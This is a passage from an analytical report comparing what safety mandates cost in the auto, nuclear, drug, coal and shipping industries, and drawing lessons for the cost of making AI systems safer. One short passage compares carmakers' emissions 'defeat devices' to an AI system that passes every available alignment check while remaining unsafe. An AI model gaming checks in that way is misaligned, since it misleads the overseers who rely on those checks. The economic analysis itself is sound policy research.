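The last column is the better guide. By that measure, the pollution controls of 1981 came close to the 10 percent threshold for a substantial tax, and just over it on the highest estimate. But that total covers every exhaust limit since the 1960s, and no single step came near 10 percent. The largest one-year increase in the records of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) came in 1981 and was $695 in 2001 dollars. This was about 5 percent of the price of a car, and it includes some equipment for saving fuel.

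Official statistics can give a much higher figure. A U.S. Department of Energy table attributes $3,865 of the $21,374 spent on an average new car in 1981, or 18 percent, to safety and emissions equipment. The table uses BLS data, which record what each new feature cost in the year it appeared. Abeles warns that adding these amounts up overstates the cost of regulation, because the total doesn't subtract the savings as equipment gets cheaper to make. NHTSA put safety equipment at about 3 percent of the price in 1980. Adding that to the estimates from Davis gives a combined share of 9 to 13 percent.

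Buyers didn't necessarily pay these amounts. Chen and colleagues could not detect the effect of the limits on car prices, and in some years average prices fell while the cost of controls rose. In one economic model they cite, carmakers absorb the whole cost in the first year and pass on about two-thirds in the next. Carmakers' profits fell sharply in both periods when the limits were tightened, but both periods coincided with recessions, which also sharply reduced demand for cars.

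### The converter and the rest of the system

In *The California Emission Experiment*, written while EPA was deciding whether to postpone the 1975 limits, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader put the cost of the catalytic converter at about $50 per car and the rest of the control system at about $70. He also cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that the controls would add $138.20 to the sticker price. At $50, the converter would have cost a little over 1 percent of the price of a car.

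Later cost increases came mainly from the equipment around the converter. In 1981 consumer spending on catalytic devices rose by 18 percent, while spending on other pollution controls rose by 51 percent, largely because of electronics. Computer control and fuel injection also improve fuel economy and how the engine runs. Carmakers would probably have adopted them eventually without emissions rules, so the cost attributable to those rules is lower than the total.

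For 1990 cars, one study priced the parts individually and counted only a quarter of the cost of fuel injection as pollution control. Chen and colleagues report the study's average as $862 for the whole system, or 4 to 5 percent of the price of a car, and $627 for equipment used only to control pollution. The two figures differ by almost exactly the inflation between 1990 and 2002, so $627 may be the $862 figure before adjustment for inflation. Costs ranged from $254 to $1,684 and were highest for European luxury cars.

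According to Nader's article, carmakers had proposed fitting catalysts only in California at first, and Universal Oil Products, which was to supply Chrysler and General Motors, told EPA that each converter would cost three or four times as much if the company produced at a tenth of its capacity. The 7 percent learning curve that NHTSA measured for air bags would give an increase of only 27 percent for the same drop in volume. The supplier stood to gain from a national rule and may have exaggerated, but a firm that has built a factory for ten times the output does face much higher unit costs. A trial in one state could therefore have made the technology look far more expensive than it would be under a national mandate.

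### Fuel, power and drivability

EPA also expected a large capability penalty. Freeman reports a forecast that cars meeting the limits would use about 15 percent more fuel than 1970 models, nearly three times the fuel penalty from the weight of all the safety equipment on a 2019 car. EPA put the extra cost of running and maintaining the controlled cars at $2.5 billion a year by 1976, compared with $4 billion a year for installing the equipment, and the running costs would keep growing as more of these cars came into use.

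In the early 1970s, before catalysts, carmakers met the first limits largely by adjusting the engine, which made cars less pleasant to drive. Bresnahan and Yao (1985), in *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, estimated that for the first standards of the 1970s, the value of this lost quality exceeded the cost of the equipment and extra fuel. The full cost of those early rules was therefore more than twice what a teardown would have found.

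Catalysts reversed much of this. Because they clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, engineers could tune the engine for driving again. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that found net savings for owners under the interim 1975 limits, $65 in one and $310 in the other. Bresnahan and Yao conclude that improvements in quality made later standards much cheaper than people had believed. They would not have found this by looking only at spending on parts, which was rising.

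Horsepower shows a similar pattern. It fell in large cars in the mid-1970s and held fairly steady in small ones. When the limits tightened again around 1980, engines shrank but their power barely changed. *The Response of the Auto Industry and Consumers* (Burke, Abeles and Chen, 2004) reports that fuel economy later improved by 60 to 75 percent over comparable 1975 models. Separate fuel economy rules and high oil prices drove much of that improvement. Cars without pollution controls might have done better still, but cars did not end up using 15 percent more fuel than in 1970.

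### How good the forecasts were

In 1973 Chrysler took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* warning that the coming emissions limits could add as much as $1,300 to the cost of owning and driving a car. That figure was $260 a year over five years, and it included fuel and maintenance as well as the higher sticker price. The equipment on a 1981 car cost at most about $450 in 1973 money. For Chrysler's figure to be right, the controls would also have had to add $850 or more in fuel and maintenance, which the evidence on fuel makes unlikely. Also in 1973, the oil company Mobil ran an advertisement titled "The $66 billion mistake."

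EPA's 1972 forecast was, if anything, too low. The agency expected the full limits to add $200 to $300 to the cost of a 1970 model, or 5 to 7 percent of the average 1972 price of an American car, $4,034. In 1981 the share was about 7 to 10 percent, even though the nitrogen oxide limit was looser than the one Congress had first set. If the forecast is instead adjusted for general inflation, it looks close to right.

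For the step from 1979 to 1981 cars, EPA forecast a cost of $388, General Motors $529 and Ford $596, in 2002 dollars. *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, compares the carmakers' figures for what each year's changes cost with EPA's. Converted to 2002 dollars, the carmakers' figures for 1980 and 1981 come to about $870 and EPA's to roughly $175. All three forecasts were therefore too high by EPA's figures and too low by the carmakers'. The carmakers' figures include fuel economy equipment, which explains some of the gap. Nobody outside the companies could see what they had actually spent, so it is hard to say which forecast was closest.

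Chen and colleagues found only one comparison of forecast and actual costs for vehicle emission controls. EPA's estimates were usually within 20 percent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' estimates ranged from 50 percent too low to 140 percent too high. This evidence is weaker than it seems because EPA did the comparison itself, and it appeared in a March 1981 report, too early to include a full year of data on the most expensive cars. Chen and colleagues conclude that regulators' projections were usually too low and carmakers' too high, and that carmakers made the larger errors.

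Some of the disagreement came from accounting. To estimate how much a part would add to the price of a car, EPA multiplied the part's cost by 1.26 and NHTSA by 1.51, so their estimates for the same part could differ by 20 percent. GAO found larger gaps between government and industry. For example, the government estimated $12 for a device that captures fuel vapour, while industry estimated $40 to $100. Carmakers seldom gave the agencies detailed data, and they treated their real costs as trade secrets.

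### The record for other regulations

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared official forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, which suggests that regulators tend to overestimate total costs.

In many cases the forecast of total cost was too high because the rule achieved less than planned. If a regulator expects firms to remove 100 tons of pollution and they remove only 60, both the cost and the benefit are smaller. In the published version of the study, Harrington and colleagues (2000) trace these errors partly to firms that did not fully comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed are a better test, and for rules from EPA and the workplace safety agency, they were too low about as often as too high.

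Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that use economic incentives and let firms choose how to cut pollution. The best-known example is the market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Early industry estimates reached $1,500 a ton, but permits traded at about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999. Forecasters had not anticipated innovation. Agencies also sometimes deliberately estimated the maximum cost, or estimated the cost of a draft rule that they later changed.

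Some rules have also cost more than forecast. EPA's estimates for three hazardous-waste rules left out batteries, fluorescent lamps and similar waste, which the rules turned out to cover. Exempting this waste later saved an estimated $200 million. Critics of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic sites, complain that it began with a few notorious sites and became huge. Even an accurate forecast of compliance costs can miss effects on the rest of the economy, which in some models add a further 30 to 50 percent.

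Later reviews haven't changed the general finding much. Morgenstern (2017), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons, but cautioned that the choice of cases may have biased the result. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, looked at studies of 13 significant EPA rules and found that only a few provided information about total cost. EPA (2014) had trouble finding enough cost data even for its own four case studies. Some industry groups dispute the finding. The construction trade association AGC, for example, asserts in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that EPA consistently underestimates costs.

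*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) notes that most studies find overestimates more common than underestimates. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is also generally above one, but a ratio somewhat above one is poor evidence of bias. If a forecaster is equally likely to guess double the true cost or half of it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though neither kind of error is more common.

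### What this implies for forecasts of AI costs

The carmakers' errors are a reason to distrust any single estimate of the alignment tax (the added cost of a safer AI system), especially one from a company that would have to pay it. They also give a rough idea of how far off such an estimate could be. The table applies the same errors to the alignment tax, assuming that computing makes up half the price of an unconstrained system.

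| Forecast compute multiplier | Forecast price share | Actual share if the forecast was 140% too high | Actual share if the forecast was 50% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9% | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 99% |

Errors of this size can move a mild tax to either side of the 10 percent threshold, but they make little difference to an extreme one. Even if the added cost of a hundredfold increase in computing turned out ten times smaller than forecast, as the price of sulphur dioxide permits did, safety would still make up 83 percent of the price. People who argue from the history of regulation that safety turns out cheaper than industry claims may well be right about the direction of the error, but no error in that history is nearly large enough to turn an extreme tax into a mild one.

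Companies' incentives are more mixed than the Chrysler advertisement suggests, because a firm may welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Harrington and colleagues give the example of DuPont, which owned patents on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. An AI developer with its own good safety method could have the same reason to make compliance sound cheap.

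More hopefully, a mandate can change what engineers work on. Before catalysts, cleaner cars drove worse, and anyone extrapolating from a 1973 car would have expected tighter emissions limits to make them worse still. Current measurements of the alignment tax may mislead in the same way if they come from crude early methods. There is already some sign of improvement in AI, where the computing overhead of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs has fallen sharply.

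But carmakers could tell when a cheaper method worked, because an inspector can measure the grams of carbon monoxide a car emits per mile. Even then, Nader accused the big American companies of fitting 1973 cars with "defeat devices", which switch off pollution controls outside the test. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system is aligned. A cheap method could pass every available check and still leave the system unsafe, so its low cost would be weak evidence that AI can be made safe cheaply.

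Carmakers also had plausible technologies to choose from within a few years. By the time of Nader's article, Honda, Mazda and Mercedes had all developed engines that he thought could meet the original 1975 limits. A fundamentally safer AI may have more in common with a new weapon or a large canal than with emissions controls, and such projects usually cost more than their planners expect. Harrington and colleagues quote a description of cost growth in defence projects as "pervasive and massive." One cause is that planners who pick the option with the lowest estimated cost for each component tend to pick options whose costs they have underestimated. Harrington and colleagues are puzzled that innovation so visibly lowers the cost of regulation but not of public projects. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether cost forecasts for safer AI are likely to be too high or too low.

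The delayed deadlines further weaken the precedent. Carmakers had five or six extra years to reach the 1981 costs and eighteen extra years to meet the original nitrogen oxide limit, so nobody knows what meeting the law on time would have cost. Cars changed slowly enough that the limits still made sense when the industry met them. If effective compute doubles every six months, it grows about 4,000-fold in six years, and a rule written for one generation of AI systems would apply to very different systems by the time it took effect.

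## Industries where safety rules took a large share of cost

After decades of rules, safety equipment and pollution controls each made up about a tenth of the price of an American car, but rules have taken a much larger share of cost in some other industries. By the mid-1970s, safety rules had roughly doubled the cost of building an American nuclear plant and accounted for about a third of the cost of its electricity. Clinical trials make up more than half the cost of developing a new drug. Mandates have therefore imposed costs as large as a substantial alignment tax, but all of these shares are far below the 98 percent of price that a hundredfold increase in computing would imply. Utilities later stopped ordering reactors, while drug companies continued with fewer new products.

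### Nuclear power: the rise in construction cost

American reactors need a federal licence, which came from the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. The early rules missed some serious dangers. Designers ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. As engineers found more ways for a reactor to fail, regulators added requirements, and the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to add pipe restraints, fire barriers and backup systems, and document where each safety-related part came from. Many of the changes applied to plants already half built.

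*An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study by the US Energy Information Administration, covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives their average "overnight" cost per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars. Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it in one night. It excludes interest and inflation, so an increase means that the plant needed more labour, materials and equipment.

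| Construction began | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Forecast months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The actual cost of the utilities' plants nearly quadrupled in eight years. The utilities' forecasts were too low by a factor of two to four, and were still too low when the plants were 90 percent complete. Unlike carmakers, who tended to overestimate what pollution rules would cost them, the utilities were forecasting the cost of something they wanted to build, and they couldn't foresee rules that regulators had not yet written.

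### From construction cost to price share

The Energy Information Administration had no direct measure of how strict the rules were, so it used the date on which construction began. With plant size, construction time and other factors held constant, overnight cost rose about 9 percent for each later year. The agency attributes this to the rules in force when construction began, less whatever the industry saved through experience. Over the eight years from 1966–67 to 1974–75, the increase compounds to

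1.09⁸ = 1.99.

A plant begun in 1974–75 would have cost $2,346 / 1.99, or about $1,180 per kilowatt, under the rules of 1966–67. The stricter rules account for the other $1,170, or 50 percent of the construction cost.

Buyers pay for electricity, though, and construction is only part of its cost. The Energy Information Administration puts capital at roughly 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, with fuel and operation making up the rest. The price share is therefore

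*s* = 0.70 × 0.50 = 35 percent.

*Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts fuel and operation at about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and capital at as little as 1 cent for the older reactors. If the capital charge rose in proportion to construction cost, it would have reached 3.8 cents for the plants begun in 1974–75, or 72 percent of the total, which is close to the 70 percent figure.

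The 9 percent could be too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that got steadily worse over those years, such as the productivity of construction workers. It could also be too low, because it excludes the effect of longer construction times. In the study, a plant that took 1 percent longer to build cost 1.2 percent more, even before interest. Construction times grew by 45 percent, which multiplies the cost by a further 1.56. Some of the delay came from rules that changed during construction and some from bad management, and the agency could not separate the two. If the rules caused all of the delay, they would account for 68 percent of the construction cost and 47 percent of the cost of the electricity.

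Other evidence gives a similar range. The Office of Technology Assessment compared earlier and later plants from the same company, with designs meant to be identical except for new rules and some improvements in construction management. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, finished in 1983, cost about 50 percent more than the first, finished in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than the two it had completed at Zion in 1973 and 1974. IFP also cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 percent increase in plant cost between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new regulation. The table converts each estimate to a share of price, assuming that capital makes up 70 percent of the cost of electricity.

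| Evidence | Added construction cost | Share of construction cost | Share of electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie 1 and 2 | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| Zion and Byron | 90% | 47% | 33% |
| Rules at start of construction | 99% | 50% | 35% |
| 1980 study cited by IFP | 176% | 64% | 45% |
| Rules plus all effects of longer construction | 211% | 68% | 47% |

All five estimates are well above the 10 percent threshold for a substantial tax. If computing makes up half the price of an AI system (*c* = 0.5), a price share of 35 percent corresponds to a safer system that needs about twice the computing.

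### Were the rules really to blame?

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) attribute a smaller role to regulation in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase, or at least 15 percent of the building's 2017 cost, came from safety staff and inspections interfering with construction work. IFP presents the 30 percent as a share of the increase for whole plants, but the containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

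The finding doesn't rule out a much larger total, because the comparison starts in 1976, after most of the increase in the Energy Information Administration's figures. The 30 percent also omits design changes made partly for safety, such as a cooling system that works without operators, which required a steel shell five times as thick.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the increase in the cost of whole nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor design they studied stayed the same over that period. Productivity in installing steel and concrete also fell sharply, five to six times faster than productivity in construction generally. A survey at six plants found that workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or had to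 wait for another crew. Some of that is plainly bad management. But constant redesign also makes it hard to have the right materials in the right place, so low productivity may be partly a result of the rules.

Costs differed widely among nuclear plants built under the same federal rules, which is the best evidence that management mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of Duke Power's McGuire plant at $840 per kilowatt and that of Long Island Lighting's Shoreham plant at about $3,500. Regional wages and building seasons explain some of this gap, but not most of it. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction spent about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager.

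Even the cheapest plant cost almost twice as much as a typical plant completed in 1971, which cost $430 per kilowatt in the same dollars. Good management kept Duke's costs from quadrupling but didn't keep them at the 1971 level. Management therefore explains much of the difference between plants of the same age, but rules are the more likely reason even well-run projects became expensive.

Another defence of the regulators is that the industry made expensive changes to existing plants necessary by selling large reactors before anyone understood them well. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, an MIT analysis, calls these changes "the inevitable result" of how the industry chose to commercialize the technology. Blaming the industry doesn't reduce the cost of safety. The same argument applies to AI, where developers deploy systems widely while researchers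 are still discovering how they fail.

Changing safety rules during construction is especially expensive. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* cites a study of plants that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Their median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident. France avoided much of this expense by finishing its engineering before construction and building many copies of two basic designs. A French plant needed about half as many hours of work per kilowatt as an American one. Some of the American cost therefore came from how regulators and builders introduced safety requirements, and a better process could probably have achieved similar safety for less.

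Experience didn't lower reactor costs in the United States either. NHTSA found that car safety devices became about 7 percent cheaper with each doubling of sales, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of American reactors more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest. Nuclear builders had less chance than factories to improve through repetition because they assembled each plant on a different site, under rules that kept changing.

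### The end of orders, and the attempt to cut costs

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after the 1970s, in large part because of cost. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that electricity from an average new nuclear plant would cost more than electricity from a coal plant, but that nuclear plants costing about $1,100 per kilowatt could still compete. The plants begun in 1974–75 would have cost close to that, about $1,180, under the rules of 1966–67. The extra safety cost may therefore have been enough by itself to make the average plant uncompetitive.

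Reactor orders would probably have fallen even without the safety rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and an eleven-year construction time made it hard to match supply to demand. Investors also learned from Three Mile Island that an accident could ruin an expensive plant without killing anyone. The safety rules were partly meant to prevent such accidents, so weaker rules might have led to more of them and cost the industry its customers. Existing reactors kept running, and nuclear power still supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2019.

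The US government is now trying to bring the cost down. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to license reactors faster, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finalized a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from military and Energy Department reactors. This was the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the order (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A further rule focuses the agency's independent safety committee on new designs and the most important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

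Faster licensing alone would save a fairly modest amount. In one of the Office of Technology Assessment's examples, completing a plant in 8 years instead of 12 cuts its cost by 12 percent after inflation. Larger savings would have to come from the construction work. IFP cites an estimate that quality control makes up 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel. Stable rules could also reduce costs, because builders would tear out and redo less work.

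Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst whose 1981 book documented the effect of regulation on nuclear costs, is now optimistic about new plants. The most recent American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 and were the most expensive ever built in the country. Komanoff (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, summarises a new paper that attributes their cost to the utility's management and forecasts that future reactors will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, half as much as Vogtle. If the paper is right, better management could save more than any of the licensing reforms. But forecasts of cheaper reactors have often been wrong, and this one has not yet been tested at an American plant.

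### New drugs: what trials cost

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could usually start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Then the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug also worked, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

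*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated the cost of developing a drug from data on 106 compounds at ten companies. The expected cost of human trials was $114.2 million per compound that entered them, but only 11.83 percent of these compounds would eventually win approval. Companies have to recover the cost of the failures from the drugs that succeed, so the trial cost per approved drug is $114.2 million / 0.1183, or $965 million. Because much of this money is spent years before the company can sell anything, DiMasi and colleagues also add the 10.5 percent annual return that investors could have earned elsewhere. All figures are in 2013 dollars.

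| | Before human trials | Human trials | Total | Share for trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $430 million | $965 million | $1,395 million | 69% |
| With cost of capital | $1,098 million | $1,460 million | $2,558 million | 57% |

Other estimates of the total are lower. Wouters, McKee and Luyten put the median at about $1 billion in 2020, using public data on 63 products. Love (2016) objects in *The Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* that the trial costs come from a confidential sample that outsiders can't check. The Tufts University centre that produced the estimate gets some of its funding from drug companies. These are good reasons to doubt the dollar figures, but they matter less for the share, which comes from how companies divided their research budgets between early work and trials. The estimate of the share changed little when DiMasi and colleagues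 varied their assumptions about timing.

The share of development cost spent on trials is an upper limit on the share attributable to safety rules, because companies would test drugs on people even if no law required it. They need to know which compounds work, and doctors and insurers want evidence. In a 1978 study, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to isolate the effect of the 1962 law by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same decline as Britain without the law, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and accounted for about 50 percent of its development cost.

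Development is only part of what patients and insurers pay for. Large drug companies spend very roughly a fifth of their revenue on research and development. If trials take 69 percent of that, they make up about 14 percent of the average price, and if half of development cost is attributable to the rules, the rules account for about 10 percent of the price. At most, this narrowly qualifies as a substantial tax. The figure averages over old and new products. A company that makes cheap copies of an old drug pays for hardly any trials, while a company with a new drug for a rare disease may have to recover the whole development cost from a few thousand patients.

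Costs have kept rising since then for reasons that have little to do with the 1962 law. In an earlier study by the same group, 21.5 percent of compounds that entered trials won approval. The trial cost per approved drug has since risen by a factor of 2.6, and the fall in the approval rate to 11.83 percent accounts for a factor of 1.8. Some of the failures may reflect a stricter standard of proof, but many compounds did not work.

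### Fewer drugs, and later ones

Patent holders don't set drug prices by adding up their costs, so a more expensive approval process may lead to fewer new drugs instead of higher prices. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman looked for this effect in a 1962 law that required proof that new drugs work. About 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the law, and only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict the number without the law, and found no sign that it would have fallen. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, and that the net harm was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

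Critics answered that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. The British decline also suggests that the fall had other causes too. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, or thalidomide may have made companies more careful everywhere. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old one the same weight as a breakthrough. If most of the missing drugs were minor variations, patients lost less than the count suggests. The British comparison still implies that the American law had a large effect, so Peltzman was probably right that it reduced innovation and wrong to attribute the whole decline to it. Even his estimate of the net harm falls just short of the threshold for a substantial tax.

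The law also delays approved drugs. In the data from DiMasi and colleagues, companies spent an average of 81 months on human trials before applying for approval, then waited 16 months for a decision. At a 10.5 percent cost of capital, the 16-month wait accounts for about $320 million of the $2,558 million, or 12 percent. These figures exclude the harm to patients who could have benefited from the drug in the meantime. The wait was longer before 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers.

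A 16-month wait doesn't make a drug less useful, but it may make an AI model obsolete. If effective compute doubles every six months, a developer that waited 16 months while its rivals continued would need 6.3 times as much compute to keep up, which is a price share of 73 percent at *c* = 0.5. An approval period of the same length could therefore cost much more for AI than for drugs, unless it applied to every serious competitor.

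### Scrubbers, tankers and coal mines

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust, usually by spraying it with a mixture of limestone and water. From 1979, federal rules effectively required one on every new American coal plant. A scrubber made up very roughly 10 to 20 percent of the cost of building a plant. It also used a few percent of the plant's electricity, a capability penalty like the extra fuel a heavier car burns. Carbon capture takes a much larger share. Fuel accounts for at least as much of the cost of coal power as construction does, so scrubbers made up about 10 percent of the price. Nearly all of that is attributable to the rule, since a utility gains nothing by cleaning the air for people downwind. Coal power kept growing for more than two decades, but the rule covered only new plants, which gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty ones running.

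The United States required double hulls on new oil tankers in 1990, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Estimates from the 1990s put the extra cost of building such a ship at roughly 10 to 17 percent, which is 9 to 15 percent of the finished ship's price. The law gave owners up to 25 years to retire their single-hulled ships, so they could replace many of them at the end of their normal lives. International rules soon required double hulls as well, which left few places to operate cheaper ships. The oil trade carried on as before. Shipping is a small part of the price of oil, and the second hull adds well under 1 percent to that price.

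In coal mining, the cost of safety rules took the form of lost productivity. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968, and the next year Congress passed a law that required better ventilation, less dust, stronger roof supports and frequent inspections. Underground mines produced nearly 16 tons of coal per worker per day in 1969 and a little over 8 tons in 1978. If labour was half the cost of a ton in 1969, this decline added about 44 percent to the total cost, which is 31 percent of the new total.

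The law caused only some of the extra cost. Mines were also hiring inexperienced workers and losing days to strikes, and high energy prices after 1973 made it worth digging poorer seams. If the law caused half of the extra cost, it accounted for about 15 percent of the price of coal. Productivity recovered and passed its old level in the 1980s with the law still in force, largely because of better machines. In the meantime, the growth in American coal output came from surface mines, which the law affected less. The death rate among miners fell by more than half during the 1970s.

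### What the expensive cases have in common

The table compares the costs attributable to safety rules. Most are rough estimates. Complying with a rule can make up a large share of the cost of one stage of production but only a small share of the final price.

| Case | Share of the regulated stage | Share of what buyers pay | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 50% of construction | 35% of nuclear electricity | New orders ended |
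| New drugs | 50% of development | 10% of drug prices | Fewer new drugs |
| Underground coal | 15% of mining | Less than 15% of delivered coal | Growth moved to surface mines |
| Scrubbers | 10–20% of construction | 10% of electricity from new coal plants | Coal power grew, old plants stayed open |
| Double hulls | 9–15% of the ship | Under 1% of oil | Little change |

Safety rules seem more likely to impose very high costs when a regulator must approve a product before it can earn anything, as with nuclear plants and new drugs. A company that has already spent a billion dollars will usually spend more to satisfy the regulator, because otherwise it loses that investment. Carmakers certify their own cars, and no single safety rule has cost them more than about 2 percent of a car's price. But prior approval doesn't seem necessary for very high costs. Coal mines didn't need approval for each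 ton they sold, and the 1969 mine safety law was still expensive.

Public fear played a part in most of these laws, which followed thalidomide, the Farmington explosion and the *Exxon Valdez*. It also affected nuclear licensing directly. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, found that public participation in licensing had a major effect on the cost of plants. The scrubber requirement is the exception, since no famous disaster led to it. It shows that an expensive rule can survive on the support of an industry that benefits from it. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states supported scrubbers because they feared that utilities would otherwise switch to cleaner western coal.

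Regulated prices and insurance hide the cost from the people who pay it. State regulators let utilities recover approved costs through electricity bills, and customers in Georgia are still paying for the Vogtle nuclear plant (Inside Climate News, *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*). Insurers pay for many drugs. Tanker owners had no such protection in a competitive world market, but they could absorb a 10 to 17 percent increase because their rivals soon faced the same rule. Regulated prices didn't save nuclear power, because utilities knew that state regulators could refuse to let them charge customers for an expensive plant.

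The availability of substitutes is probably the best guide to how safety rules affect an industry's output. Drug companies and tanker operators kept selling because a patient with a serious illness may have only one effective drug, and nothing else can carry oil across an ocean as cheaply as a tanker. Utilities could build coal plants instead of reactors, and coal buyers could turn from underground mines to surface mines, so business moved to whatever the rules affected less. Old coal plants were also a substitute for new ones with scrubbers. The closest substitute for a safer AI system is a less safe one with the same abilities, and a customer can often switch by changing a few lines of code. If a mandate left such systems on the market, safer AI would lose business to them as nuclear power did to coal, even if safety took the same share of its price as it has in the drug industry for decades.

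## Costly mandates that were weakened, delayed or withdrawn

Nearly all the mandates described so far are still in force, which may make them a misleading sample. Governments can drop a rule that costs too much, and if they usually do, the remaining rules will look affordable however much safety costs. Suppose regulators propose equal numbers of rules with price shares of 5 and 40 percent, and 90 percent of the cheap rules survive but only 10 percent of the expensive ones. The average price share is then 22.5 percent for the proposed rules but 8.5 percent for those that survive. Predicting how an expensive AI mandate would fare from the surviving rules alone would be far too optimistic.

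American rules that failed, or nearly did, partly support this worry. Three rules that would have cost more than 40 percent of the product's price all failed or nearly failed. But Congress took little more than a year to end one of the cheapest safety rules ever written, and a rule that costs 17 to 19 percent of the product's price has remained in place since 2015. Cost was seldom the only reason a rule failed, and in some cases it barely mattered.

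### Carbon capture at coal plants

Carbon capture equipment passes a power plant's exhaust through a solvent that absorbs carbon dioxide. Heating the solvent releases the gas, which pumps compress and send underground. These steps use energy the plant could otherwise sell. Capturing 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from a new coal plant takes a little over a fifth of its output, so each unit of electricity needs about 28 percent more coal. That is about five times the percentage increase in a car's fuel use from the weight of its safety equipment.

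In 2015 EPA limited new coal plants to 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which a modern plant could meet by capturing 16 to 23 percent of its emissions. EPA estimated that electricity would cost roughly $76 to $95 per megawatt-hour without capture and $92 to $117 with it, so capture would account for 17 to 19 percent of the cost with capture. The rule has survived mostly because it affected hardly anyone, since cheap natural gas had already stopped utilities from building coal plants.

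EPA (2026) now proposes to repeal this limit and all its other remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. It estimates that the repeal would save $370 million over 20 years, or less than $20 million a year for the whole industry.

A second rule, from 2024, required existing coal plants that would operate beyond 2038 to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide by 2032. It required the same of new gas plants that run most of the time. Engineers at the Department of Energy had estimated that 90 percent capture raises the cost of electricity from a new coal plant from about $80 to about $140 per megawatt-hour, a price share of 43 percent. The share would be higher for an old plant whose owner has already paid for the boiler.

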